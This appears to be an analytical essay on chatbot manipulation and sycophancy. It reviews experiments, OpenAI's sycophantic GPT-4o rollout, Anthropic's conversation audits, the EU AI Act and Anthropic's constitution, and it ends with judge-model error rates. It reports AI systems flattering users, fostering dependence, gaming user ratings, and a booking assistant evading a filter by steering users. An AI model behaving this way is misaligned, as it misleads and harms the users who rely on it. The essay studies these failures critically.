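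In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the chatbot's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when it had no such instructions. Both versions changed more minds than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. The instructions mattered more on other topics, where they made the chatbot better at strengthening people's existing beliefs about investments and at reversing their preferences about supplements. Without the instructions, the chatbot was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences about supplements.

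The results for individual tactics were also mixed. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's goal if it appealed to fear or guilt, but more likely to if it disparaged other groups. These are only correlations. The chatbot may, for instance, have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

The policy results show how much the choice of definition matters. Under a definition by method, the instructed chatbot would count as manipulative more than three times as often as the other. Under a definition by outcome, the two would hardly differ, and under a definition by intent, both might count as manipulative, since each was steering people towards a goal that those people didn't know about. The outcome measure also includes changes that nobody would object to, since a participant who moved because the chatbot made a good point counts the same as one who moved because it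 frightened them. The funds and supplements were fictitious, so nobody was harmed by choosing the wrong one.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between tactics and effects. Its 1,035 participants, in Britain and the United States, sought everyday advice from GPT-4o, which for some of them had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation, and none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs had moved. Language models asked to predict the movement directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5, though even 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation.

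One of their scenarios resembles the widower's: a user says they feel lonely and have no one to talk to. A chatbot with the harmful aim of increasing dependence might offer to be the one place they can always come to, while one with a beneficial aim would give support that helps them manage without it. The researchers measured whether users came to agree more that AI can provide emotional support. But a user could come to believe this because the chatbot supported them well, so the change in belief doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong.

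### Arguments that survive disclosure

Some of the best evidence about persuasion toward true beliefs comes from people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 believers to describe a theory and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, compared with people who chatted about something unrelated, and the effect lasted at least two months.

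The result left open whether the facts or people's rapport with the chatbot had changed their minds. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested this by varying the conversation. The effect persisted when the chatbot disclosed that it was trying to persuade, when the researchers told it to inform rather than persuade, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding a conversation. The effect shrank substantially only when the chatbot had to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. Participants' own accounts also linked larger changes to the facts rather than to rapport or empathy.

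Disclosure had a very different effect in Smith, Eslami and colleagues' *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), in which 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative passages, explained how they worked and named the goal they might serve. People who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than people who did not. They also considered its advice more biased and the chatbot less ethical and less reliable.

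These findings suggest testing an influence by asking whether it would still work if the person knew about it. The woman who believes that vaccines cause autism can learn that the chatbot is meant to change her mind and still find its evidence convincing. The patient might be less reassured if she learned that her chatbot soothes everyone, even though what it told her is true. This test would distinguish the twin from the original.

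The comparison is not quite fair, however, because one disclosure told people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, while the other told them which passages were manipulative. Smith and colleagues did not put the same labels on an honest chatbot, so we don't know how much resistance the word "manipulative" would produce by itself. A vague disclosure can also fail to protect people. Telling some of Cheng and colleagues' participants that an AI had written the advice did not reduce its influence on them.

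Persuasion by facts can also lead people to contested conclusions. The Google DeepMind researchers cite experiments in which chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. In an election, each side can usually find true facts that favour it, so which facts the persuader chooses matters more than when the claim is simply false. Disclosing the chatbot's goal warns voters that it has selected its facts, but doesn't give them the facts it left out.

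### Comfort, loneliness and dependence

Comfort is harder to test, because it may help someone this evening and harm them over months. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that, in the short term, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In a separate week-long study, the chatbot continued to reduce loneliness each day. Feeling heard helped explain the benefit. This supports the view that the widower's relief is real and gives him a good reason to tap the thumbs-up.

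Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Because participants chose how much to use it, we can't tell whether heavier use caused these differences or lonely people turned to the chatbot more. All participants had a chatbot, so we also can't tell how they would have fared without one.

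The two results are compatible with the widower's case, in which each evening brings relief but makes every later evening slightly worse. They do not show that his case is typical. A 2026 review, *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, separates risks that researchers have observed, including emotional reliance among some heavy users, from risks they infer from companies' incentive to keep people talking. It treats the inferred risks as hypotheses to test rather than established harms to the population.

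Two other sources link dependence more directly to agreement. A survey, *How AI sycophancy shapes learner autonomy in digitalized learning*, found that students who considered their AI tutor more sycophantic reported more dependence on it and less autonomy, while those who felt it challenged them reported the opposite. Students who already depend on a tutor might also perceive it differently, so the survey can't establish which came first. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of delusions associated with AI, cites work by Moore and colleagues in which people kept talking for longer after chatbots endorsed their delusions or told them they were very important. A company that measured success by conversation length would have rated these conversations highly.

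### OpenAI's tests before the GPT-4o update

Before releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. These reactions included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured it. The company gave the favourable numbers more weight than its testers' impressions and approved the release.

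The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early use, user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI believed that the combined changes, including the new signal from thumbs ratings, had weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It wrote that such feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the problem. It added that the ratings had some value, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

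Thumbs ratings therefore helped both to train the new version and to decide whether the training had worked. If users reward flattery, a model that learned to flatter them in training will also score well on the test, and the flattery will look like an improvement. The testers' unease was useful because they were judging the model's behaviour rather than enjoying its help.

OpenAI's posts don't include the ratings, so we can't tell from the episode how many people liked being flattered. The quick reversal also doesn't show that users always detect flattery soon. This version was so crude that people complained within a weekend, and a subtler one might have kept its good ratings.

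### Ratings of real conversations

Anthropic's records give a broader view of what users reward. For *Who's in Charge?*, researchers used Claude models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, without reading them. They looked for three ways a conversation might leave someone less in charge of their own life: by distorting their picture of reality, replacing their moral judgement with the chatbot's, or taking over decisions and actions that ought to express their own values.

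Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort reality, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

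In these conversations, some users proposed something, such as that their colleagues were conspiring against them, and the chatbot emphatically confirmed it. They then built on its answer and asked for more confirmation. This was more common than the chatbot inventing falsehoods itself, which it seldom did. Other users asked it to judge whether a partner was abusive, or to write messages to a lover, which they apparently sent unchanged. In conversations that suggested moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, about a quarter of users seemed to have no working support from other people.

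The researchers applied the same classification to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so a tendency to rate, say, relationship advice more generously than software help doesn't fully explain it.

They also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Ratings were again above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief, but well below average when users had acted against their own values or judgement. In the larger sample, for example, some users sent a message the chatbot had written for them and then returned to say "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their intuition.

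The classification method partly produces this pattern, so it is weaker evidence that approval changes with hindsight than it appears. The signs of a distorted action often included an expression of regret, and people who express regret are likely to give a thumbs-down. Likewise, one sign of a distorted belief was a user saying that the chatbot had opened their eyes, which a satisfied user would also say, whether the belief was true or false.

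The findings have other limitations. Most users never rate anything, and those who do may be unusual. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The classifier came within one level of people's judgments in over 95% of checks, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. Some flagged users may have wanted to hand over a decision, and been right to. The researchers suggest that the ratings could reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others.

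A further test examined the effect of placing a reward model between users and the chatbot's training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations in which the chatbot's next reply could take over someone's judgement. The researchers kept the 360 most likely to produce such replies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, then picked the best. Picking from more replies barely changed the share that took over the user's judgement. Training on broader standards thus seems to have removed most of the preference for such replies found in raw user ratings, without creating a preference for leaving people in charge.

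### Users who noticed, and users who wanted it

Not everyone who recognises sycophancy dislikes it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written in a Reddit community for ChatGPT users in the second half of 2025. The researchers read a selection closely to identify themes and used keyword lists to estimate how common each theme was.

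Many users found the flattery merely irritating, especially when every answer began by praising the question. Others described more serious harm. One user with health anxiety complained that the chatbot supplied statistics about illness whenever asked, which fed the anxiety. About 9% of the discussion expressed serious concern, including that the chatbot approved of people cutting off friends who were trying to help them. About 1.4% concerned addiction or something similar.

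Users also invented their own tests. Some presented their work as someone else's, or asked a rival chatbot the same question. One user planning a company with ChatGPT deliberately proposed bad ideas and found that it supported them all. The writer could submit a chapter he knows is poor and see whether the chatbot says that it, too, has promise.

But some people facing trauma, mental illness or isolation sought out affirmation and said that it helped them. Noshin and colleagues conclude that developers should take context into account and not try to eliminate sycophancy. This disagreement may partly be about the word "sycophancy". Noshin and colleagues use it for excessive agreeableness in general, while Li and colleagues' definition covers warmth towards a suffering person only if it also compromises the truth. A user can therefore value what Noshin and colleagues call sycophancy without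 wanting to be misled.

These accounts don't show how most users feel, because people fooled by flattery don't know to post about it. A user's report that affirmation helped also doesn't settle whether it did, since someone growing dependent on a chatbot might say the same. But the accounts are better evidence than a thumbs-up, because these users give reasons, and a few describe wanting comfort while knowing what kind they were getting.

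### What a thumbs-up can reveal

A rating helps to distinguish good comfort from flattery only if users respond to them differently. Let *G* be good comfort, *F* flattery, and *U* a thumbs-up. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a reply was good comfort after it receives a thumbs-up are

the odds beforehand × *P*(*U* | *G*) / *P*(*U* | *F*).

Suppose half of a chatbot's comforting replies are good and half are flattery. If users approve of 90% of each, the developer learns nothing from a thumbs-up about which kind of reply it was. If they approve of 95% of the flattery but only 85% of the good comfort, a thumbs-up lowers the chance that a reply is good from 50% to about 47%.

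Collecting more ratings does not fix this. If ten users independently approve of the same reply, the chance that it is good falls to about 25%, because each approval is slight evidence against it. The numbers are invented, but Cheng and colleagues' participants did rate endorsement above criticism, and Naveed and Fain's participants gave similar scores to chatbots that differed greatly in how easily they abandoned the truth. For a spreadsheet formula, users can see whether it works, so the fraction would be well above 1 and more ratings would help.

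People judge advice better in hindsight when events show them whether it was good. Someone who sends a message the chatbot wrote may get an angry reply within minutes, but someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy may never see anything they recognise as a refutation. Most of the users in Anthropic's records who acted on such beliefs expressed no regret. People whom a chatbot has talked out of a conspiracy theory may be just as content, so lasting approval doesn't show whether a chatbot has corrected someone's beliefs or misled them.

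The patient will get her biopsy result within days and can then reconsider how she rated the chatbot. But if the lump is benign, she will be as grateful to the twin as to the original, because both told her the same thing and were right. Only patients with bad news would have reason to change their ratings, and the developer would have to ask them. The widower will get no such result. He can compare tonight with last night, but he can't know how his year would have gone without the chatbot.

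## How laws and developers' rulebooks word the line

Lawmakers and developers have to write rules for chatbots that a regulator or a language model can apply, even without a reliable way to tell good comfort from bad. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, and Anthropic sets rules for its Claude models in a document that it uses to train them. A ban needs a high threshold because it has to allow advertising, teaching and therapy, but a developer can hold its own model to a stricter standard than the law does.

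### Four conditions in the EU AI Act

*Article 5* of the Act lists the prohibited practices. The first, in paragraph 1(a), concerns "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban has applied since February 2025, and a system falls under it only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
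2. The system uses a technique of one of the three kinds.
3. The technique aims to distort people's behaviour substantially, or has that effect. It does so by weakening their ability to make an informed decision, and they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result is significant harm to them or to someone else, or such harm is reasonably likely.

The Act does not define any of the three kinds of technique. *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explains how the European Commission interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

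The Commission's description of subliminal techniques covers much more than images that flash by too fast to notice. A technique can qualify if people remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions. Read literally, this condition, like the broadest version of the hidden-influence view, excludes very little of what a chatbot does.

Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine a person's autonomy and free choice, typically by exploiting biases or psychological vulnerabilities. A technique can count even if the person is fully aware of it, as long as she cannot control or resist it. A guilt trip can therefore count, although the hidden-influence view excludes it. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving. Like Kenton and colleagues' definition, this one lists alternative methods, any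 of which can qualify, but it also requires serious harm.

To judge whether a technique distorts behaviour, the European Commission borrows from consumer law. Authorities normally ask how the technique is likely to affect an average member of the group it targets, but they can consider a particular person instead when a system tailors its influence to individuals. This exception matters for chatbots trained on ratings. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot with 2% gameable users, and it gave everyone else appropriate advice, so a test based on the average user would have missed the harm to the gameable users.

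The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Whether it is significant depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it can be undone. The Commission adds that psychological harm may build up without being obvious at first.

### Intent and gamed ratings

According to the European Commission, a system can meet the "purposefully" condition even if no human intended it to manipulate anyone. One of the Commission's examples effectively describes training on user feedback. In it, a system may learn manipulative techniques because they can "game" reinforcement learning from human feedback.

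Lawmakers also extended the ban to unintended effects. The original proposal covered only systems meant to change behaviour, and the final text added systems that have this effect even if it isn't intended, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The Commission gives the example of a wellbeing chatbot that urges some users to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if a user could foreseeably follow that advice and have a heart attack, even though the provider only wanted to make people healthier.

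Manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental" is exempt if the company took suitable precautions against any serious harm that was reasonably likely. The guidelines do not explain how to tell incidental behaviour from learned behaviour. A reply that a system produces once by chance is surely incidental, but a habit reinforced in training because users rewarded it is hard to call incidental. A developer would also find it hard to call such a habit unforeseeable, now that OpenAI has publicly described how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed to a sycophantic model.

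Even so, the Commission does not treat the incentive itself as an offence. A company may train on ratings, and its system falls under the ban only if it uses one of the listed techniques and serious harm is likely to follow.

### Lawful persuasion and supportive systems

The ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion. According to the European Commission, a persuasive system gives relevant and accurate information, is open about its aims and how it works, and helps people evaluate what they hear. It may appeal to emotions as well as reason. Manipulation usually involves covert techniques and often benefits the manipulator at the person's expense.

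This description of persuasion sets a high standard, since no one expects even a doctor to explain why her manner reassures people. But a reply that falls short of it is not necessarily manipulative, and a manipulative reply is still legal under this provision if it is unlikely to do serious harm.

Two of the Commission's examples involve subliminal techniques that help people. In the first, an app uses them to teach a foreign language. The Commission does not regard this as manipulation if the app is open about what it does and users freely agree. In the second, a therapeutic chatbot uses them to get people to stop smoking. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because the health benefit outweighs any temporary discomfort that quitting may cause. It doesn't mention whether the smokers consented, so the chatbot's technique is only outside the ban, whereas consent makes the app's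 technique legitimate.

The Commission also describes two companion chatbots. One uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages behaviour resembling addiction, and may contribute to suicide. The Commission gives this as an example of the psychological harm that the ban is meant to prevent. The other has a humanlike design that makes users more engaged, but it remains legal because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Both could send the same messages on a given day, so telling them apart requires knowing what happens to their users over months.

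### Undefined terms and slow harm

Critics objected to the Act's vagueness before it was final. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) examined the European Parliament's draft of June 2023 and proposed definitions for its main terms. They defined purposefully manipulative techniques by combining incentive, intent and covertness, three of the axes that Carroll, Chan and colleagues described. The Commission later cited the same work by Carroll and colleagues but required neither a human's intention nor covertness, so its reading covers more accidental manipulation and more open pressure. Franklin and colleagues' definition would make manipulation easier to distinguish from ordinary influence, but they admit that guilt trips are a problem for any definition that relies on covertness.

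They also proposed that a decision is informed only if the person understands the matter, has accurate information, understands the AI's influence and has not been manipulated. The last requirement would make the ban circular, since we would have to identify manipulation before we could tell whether a technique had impaired an informed decision. The Commission's account of an informed decision avoids this because it depends on whether the person understands the options, their risks and benefits, and the system's possible effects on her behaviour.

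Franklin and colleagues also objected that the draft protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. This applies directly to ratings, because a system that learns what people prefer can change those preferences in the process. The change might lead to harmful behaviour only much later, when it would be difficult to trace. They wanted the Act to prohibit distorting preferences as such. The final text still refers only to behaviour, although the Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as part of an impaired decision. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this criterion highly subjective and expects it to be hard to apply. It also regards the overall threshold for the ban as high.

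Krook (2025) argues in *Manipulation and the AI Act* that the Act is poorly suited to chatbots because they can cause harm through conversations that each seem insignificant. A chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood for months without sending any message that looks dangerous. Krook accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but thinks it is unlikely to prevent this kind. An authority would have to show that the chatbot's technique probably caused the decline, even though other events in the person's life could have contributed. The Commission says that a provider may be unable to foresee depression caused by events in a user's life that the system has no information about.

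Krook also doubts that labels help much. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are not human, and the Commission expects this to reduce deception. But a user can become attached to a chatbot while knowing that it is not human, and Krook cites growing evidence that such labels can deepen trust. Cheng and colleagues found that advice labelled as AI-written was just as influential, which supports Krook's doubt that labels help but not the claim that they can deepen trust.

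### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes at length the values and behaviour that the company wants its general-access models to have. Its main authors, Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, addressed it primarily to Claude. They generally prefer to explain their reasons and rely on the model's judgement rather than give it strict rules, which shapes how they write about influence.

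Anthropic's guidelines for Claude define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This definition is based on bypassing reason, but it also requires some intent, since the system must be attempting to influence someone. The word "illegitimate" would leave the definition nearly empty if the guidelines did not also give examples. Claude may share evidence, give demonstrations and make sound arguments. It may appeal to emotions or self-interest if the appeal is accurate and relevant. It may not use bribery or exploit psychological weaknesses and biases to convince people.

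Like the trickery account, the condition on emotional appeals distinguishes between Barnhill's two guilt trips. But to apply the condition, Claude has to judge what someone ought to feel.

Askell and Carlsmith hold Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most people set for themselves. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present, or create false impressions through true statements, misleading framing or selective emphasis. Yet it may choose what to emphasise out of compassion. If someone's pet has died of an illness that a vet could have treated earlier, Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have been done. It can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were at the time, and that their grief reflects how much they cared. Whether this is kindness or selective emphasis depends on what the owner ends up believing.

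Separate passages cover dependence. A person's reliance on Claude is acceptable if they would endorse it on reflection, as when a programmer wants working code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. Claude can give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. It should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and people should leave feeling better off. Endorsement on reflection raises the same difficulty here as it did for Alice and her diet, and a thumbs-up already measures something close to whether people feel better off.

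In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that separating manipulation from respectful influence "can get ethically complicated". They ask Claude to draw the line using everything it understands about human ethics. This leaves much of the definition to Claude, whose influence the constitution is meant to limit.

### The disclosure test

Askell and Carlsmith consider it a red flag for manipulation if Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out.

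The test works well on Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which brought up bad weather when it had failed to book a trip. The traveller would be annoyed to learn that the assistant was steering the conversation away from the failure. The test depends on the purpose of the remark, which a judge model could not determine from the wording.

The two halves of the test can give different answers. A chatbot that has learned to justify harmful advice as care, as the therapy chatbot did in its scratchpad, might report no discomfort. The woman who believes that vaccines cause autism might be furious to learn that the chatbot had set out to change her mind, even though it used only good evidence, so her anger would be a false alarm. The test can also miss open pressure. If Janice's father told her that he was trying to make her feel guilty, she would learn nothing new. Askell and Carlsmith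 call the result a red flag, not proof, which seems right.

Askell and Carlsmith's test also differs from asking whether an influence would still work if disclosed, because their test depends partly on how people would feel about the influence. The facts used to talk people out of conspiracy theories passed the disclosure test, but some of those people may still have been upset.

Neither half of the heuristic reliably identifies a twin, because a model can disclose only the information it has about itself. The patient's chatbot could comfortably write that it was trying to calm her with a true fact, but it might have no information that training selected soothing replies for their ratings. The developer knows this and could apply the heuristic to the training by asking whether users would be upset to learn how the company chose these replies.

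Another exercise in the constitution comes closer to exposing the twin. For requests that some people might misuse, Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose its response as a policy for all of them. If we imagine 1,000 frightened patients, a policy of soothing them all looks much worse than one soothing reply, because it also reassures the women who urgently need treatment.

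### Replies on which the two texts disagree

The Act and the constitution often give the same result in extreme cases, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. They differ when a questionable method does no serious harm, or when harm occurs without any attempt to manipulate. The verdicts below apply their wording to four replies or patterns of reply. No court or company has ruled on these examples.

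| Reply or pattern | EU AI Act | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden subliminal messages that help people stop smoking | Outside the ban, because significant harm is unlikely | Illegitimate, because they bypass people's reason |
| Telling a man with an untreatable tumour that his tests found nothing serious | Outside the ban unless serious harm is likely | Contrary to honesty, however kind the purpose |
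| Correcting the vaccine myth in a way that leaves the woman believing vaccines have no side effects | Probably outside the ban | Deceptive, because it uses selective emphasis |
| Making users seriously dependent through a learned habit, with no plan to do so | Possibly banned because of its effect | Not clearly manipulation, but contrary to the guidance on reliance |

In the first three rows, the constitution is stricter because its standard applies to the method whether or not anyone is harmed. The Act does not endorse these methods, and other EU laws still apply. Consumer law, for example, does not require significant harm, and the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a distorting way.

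In the last row, the Act's manipulation clause reaches further than the constitution's definition of manipulation, contrary to the usual assumption that a developer's ideals go beyond the law. The Act's clause can cover an unplanned habit because it includes effects. The constitution defines manipulation in terms of an attempt, so it covers such a habit only through its separate guidance on dependence.

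### The four cases under both texts

The Act does not forbid the reply, because the patient has heard something true and no serious harm follows from her relief. But the Act bans systems, not single replies, so what the twin tells other patients also counts. If it reassures women whose lumps are probably malignant, and some of them delay treatment, all four conditions could hold. The Commission excuses some accidental falsehoods by generative AI, but not when the company offers the system for sensitive uses such as health. Even the reply that happens to be true would fall short of the constitution, under which Claude should assert only what it believes and convey no more confidence than it has.

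According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban is meant to stop systems from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". The twin arguably treats the patient this way, as a source of ratings. But that purpose is not one of the ban's conditions, so a company does not break the law merely by using her fear to get a thumbs-up.

Encouraging the writer is almost certainly legal, even if the twin praises every draft. He might waste five years on a bad novel, but that would rarely count as significant harm, and he might have wasted them anyway. But Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to give its honest assessment and avoid "empty validation", so it may tell him the draft has promise only if it thinks so. Most sycophancy is likewise legal but against the developer's rulebook.

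The vaccine correction is the easiest case under both texts. The chatbot persuades the woman with evidence she can check, and the constitution's concern for balance applies mainly where experts or moral traditions disagree. The twin also passes, as long as its training keeps rewarding evidence, because neither text requires a system to have learned good arguments for a good reason.

The widower's case shows how much both texts leave out. The Act protects behaviour, and the constitution's definition of manipulation covers beliefs and actions. Comfort changes how he feels, so either text covers it only if it also changes what he believes or does, such as leading him to stay at home instead of seeing friends. A separate part of the Act protects people made vulnerable by age, disability or their social or economic situation, but the European Commission excludes loneliness from these vulnerabilities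 because anyone may experience it. Exploiting his loneliness could still fall under the main ban if it seriously harmed him, but an authority would have to establish that the chatbot, and not grief, had kept him from his friends.

The constitution gives a developer something more specific to ask for, which is interest in whether the user has other support. The chatbot in the original case listens and asks about his wife but never shows this interest, so it falls slightly short. Asking once whether he has called his sister might fix that. The twin could also learn to ask this if lonely people rated the question highly, but training would remove it if they found it tactless and rated it down.

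## Why an unclear line makes a training target hard to specify

To train a model against manipulation, a developer has to turn a definition into a score that a computer can give to thousands of replies. The four kinds of definition would produce different scores even for the four cases. The table applies one version of each:

- Method means bypassed reason, as far as anyone can judge it from the words.
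- Intent means Klenk's indifference.
- Incentive means the strict rule that influence is illegitimate if changing the rater could raise the reward.
- Harm means leaving the person worse off than they would have been without the chatbot.

"Disputed" marks a verdict on which people who accept the same definition could disagree.

| | Method | Intent | Incentive | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient, original | Legitimate | Legitimate | Depends on its reward | Legitimate |
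| Patient, twin | Legitimate | Manipulation | Manipulation | Legitimate |
| Writer, original | Disputed | Legitimate | Depends on its reward | Depends on the novel |
| Writer, twin | Disputed | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on the novel |
| Vaccine myth, original | Legitimate | Legitimate | Depends on its reward | Legitimate |
| Vaccine myth, twin | Legitimate | Disputed | Manipulation | Legitimate |
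| Widower, original | Disputed | Disputed | Depends on its reward | Depends on the following months |
| Widower, twin | Disputed | Manipulation | Manipulation | Depends on the following months |

A twin always gets the same verdict as its original when judged by method or harm. The two usually get different verdicts when judged by intent or incentive, and every pair differs in at least one of those two columns. But nobody can determine intent or incentive from a transcript.

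Klenk points out that designers who start from different conceptions of manipulation will probably build different systems. A developer who defined manipulation by harm would not retrain the patient's twin unless it hurt other patients. One who used the strict incentive rule would retrain it, along with any chatbot whose reward depended on how well patients slept.

Klenk also distinguishes two standards for choosing a conception of manipulation. By the narrow standard, a good conception covers all cases of manipulation and nothing else. By the broad standard, the practical and moral effects of using it also count. Klenk leaves open how to weigh the two. A training target has to do reasonably well by the broad standard, because a developer cannot train a model on a definition that nobody can measure, however accurate it is.

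### Where a definition enters training

People can label replies as manipulative or acceptable, and a reward model can learn to predict the labels. But the labellers see only the conversation, so they don't know why the chatbot wrote the reply, whether the writer's draft is any good, or how the widower is doing six months later.

The reward model also has to learn what the approved replies have in common, and it may learn the wrong feature. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public collections of human preferences between chatbot replies. The share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user exceeded the share in which it agreed less by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where the user was right, so the people choosing had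 good reason to prefer agreement. A model trained on their choices could still learn that agreement earns reward whether or not the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not test this by training a model on the choices.

A developer can instead give a judge model a written rubric. The judge needs the relevant facts, such as the patient's actual chances, and the rubric has to describe good conduct without accidentally describing something worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that "validate" users' views and penalized replies that "challenge the user's position".

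The researchers then trained a small Llama model on rubrics for 20 such values, and on rubrics for their 20 opposites. Models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests on average, compared with 36.9% for the second set. For supportiveness, the gap was six percentage points. The researchers had chosen these 20 values because judges applying them tended to favour sycophancy, whereas some randomly chosen values favoured it and others disfavoured it. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant rubric can go wrong, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

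A third option is to reduce the reward in proportion to how much a reply changes the person. The developer then has to measure the person's state of mind after the reply and estimate what it would have been otherwise, usually from their messages alone. Carroll, Chan and colleagues mention a heavy penalty on influence as one possible way to remove an incentive. But under such a penalty, a chatbot would lose more reward for correcting the vaccine myth than for leaving the woman slightly less sure of it. Path-specific objectives don't penalise change, but they also require an estimate of what the person's state of mind would have been otherwise.

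Finally, a developer can write a principle in ordinary language and train the model to follow it, as Anthropic does with Askell and Carlsmith's constitution. But the model has to interpret the principle without a record of which replies raters rewarded in its training. The patient's twin could therefore follow a rule against manipulation and still soothe everybody.

Whichever option the developer chooses, training usually scores a reply long before the person could come to regret it.

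### A judge that catches 90%

Suppose a chatbot writes 10,000 replies, and everyone agrees that 200 of them are manipulative. A judge model correctly flags 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Legitimate | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 27% of the flagged replies are manipulative, because legitimate replies are much more common than manipulative ones. Removing every reply the judge flagged still looks like a success, since manipulation falls from 2% of the replies to 0.2%.

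Although there are only 20 missed replies, they matter because they probably share a feature that the judge cannot detect, and training will reward that feature if users rate the replies highly. Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of such replies by *e*, about 2.7, as in Shapira and colleagues' model when β = 1 and these replies have a reward advantage of 1. If the judge keeps missing them, they make up 0.6% of replies after one round, 4% after three and 24% after five. Real training is less regular, but something similar happened with Williams and colleagues' booking assistant, which learned to discourage trips after a filter had removed its false claims.

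Most of the 490 wrongly flagged replies are likely to come from emotional conversations, because the judge is looking for emotional influence. If 1,000 of the legitimate replies offer comfort and 400 of the mistakes fall among them, the judge flags 40% of the comforting replies but only 1% of the others. A chatbot trained to avoid flagged replies would then learn to avoid comforting people. If the mistakes were spread evenly, they would do little damage, because the judge would flag only one in 20 legitimate replies of each kind.

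The example so far assumes that everyone agrees which 200 replies are manipulative. Suppose a broader definition also covers another 1,000, including much of the comfort and encouragement. The judge still catches 180 of the original 200. If it flags 5% of the disputed 1,000, as it does with other replies outside the narrow definition, it catches another 50, or 230 of 1,200 in total. Its success rate falls from 90% to 19%, even though it has flagged the same replies. A more accurate judge would not solve this, because someone still has to choose the definition used to measure its accuracy.

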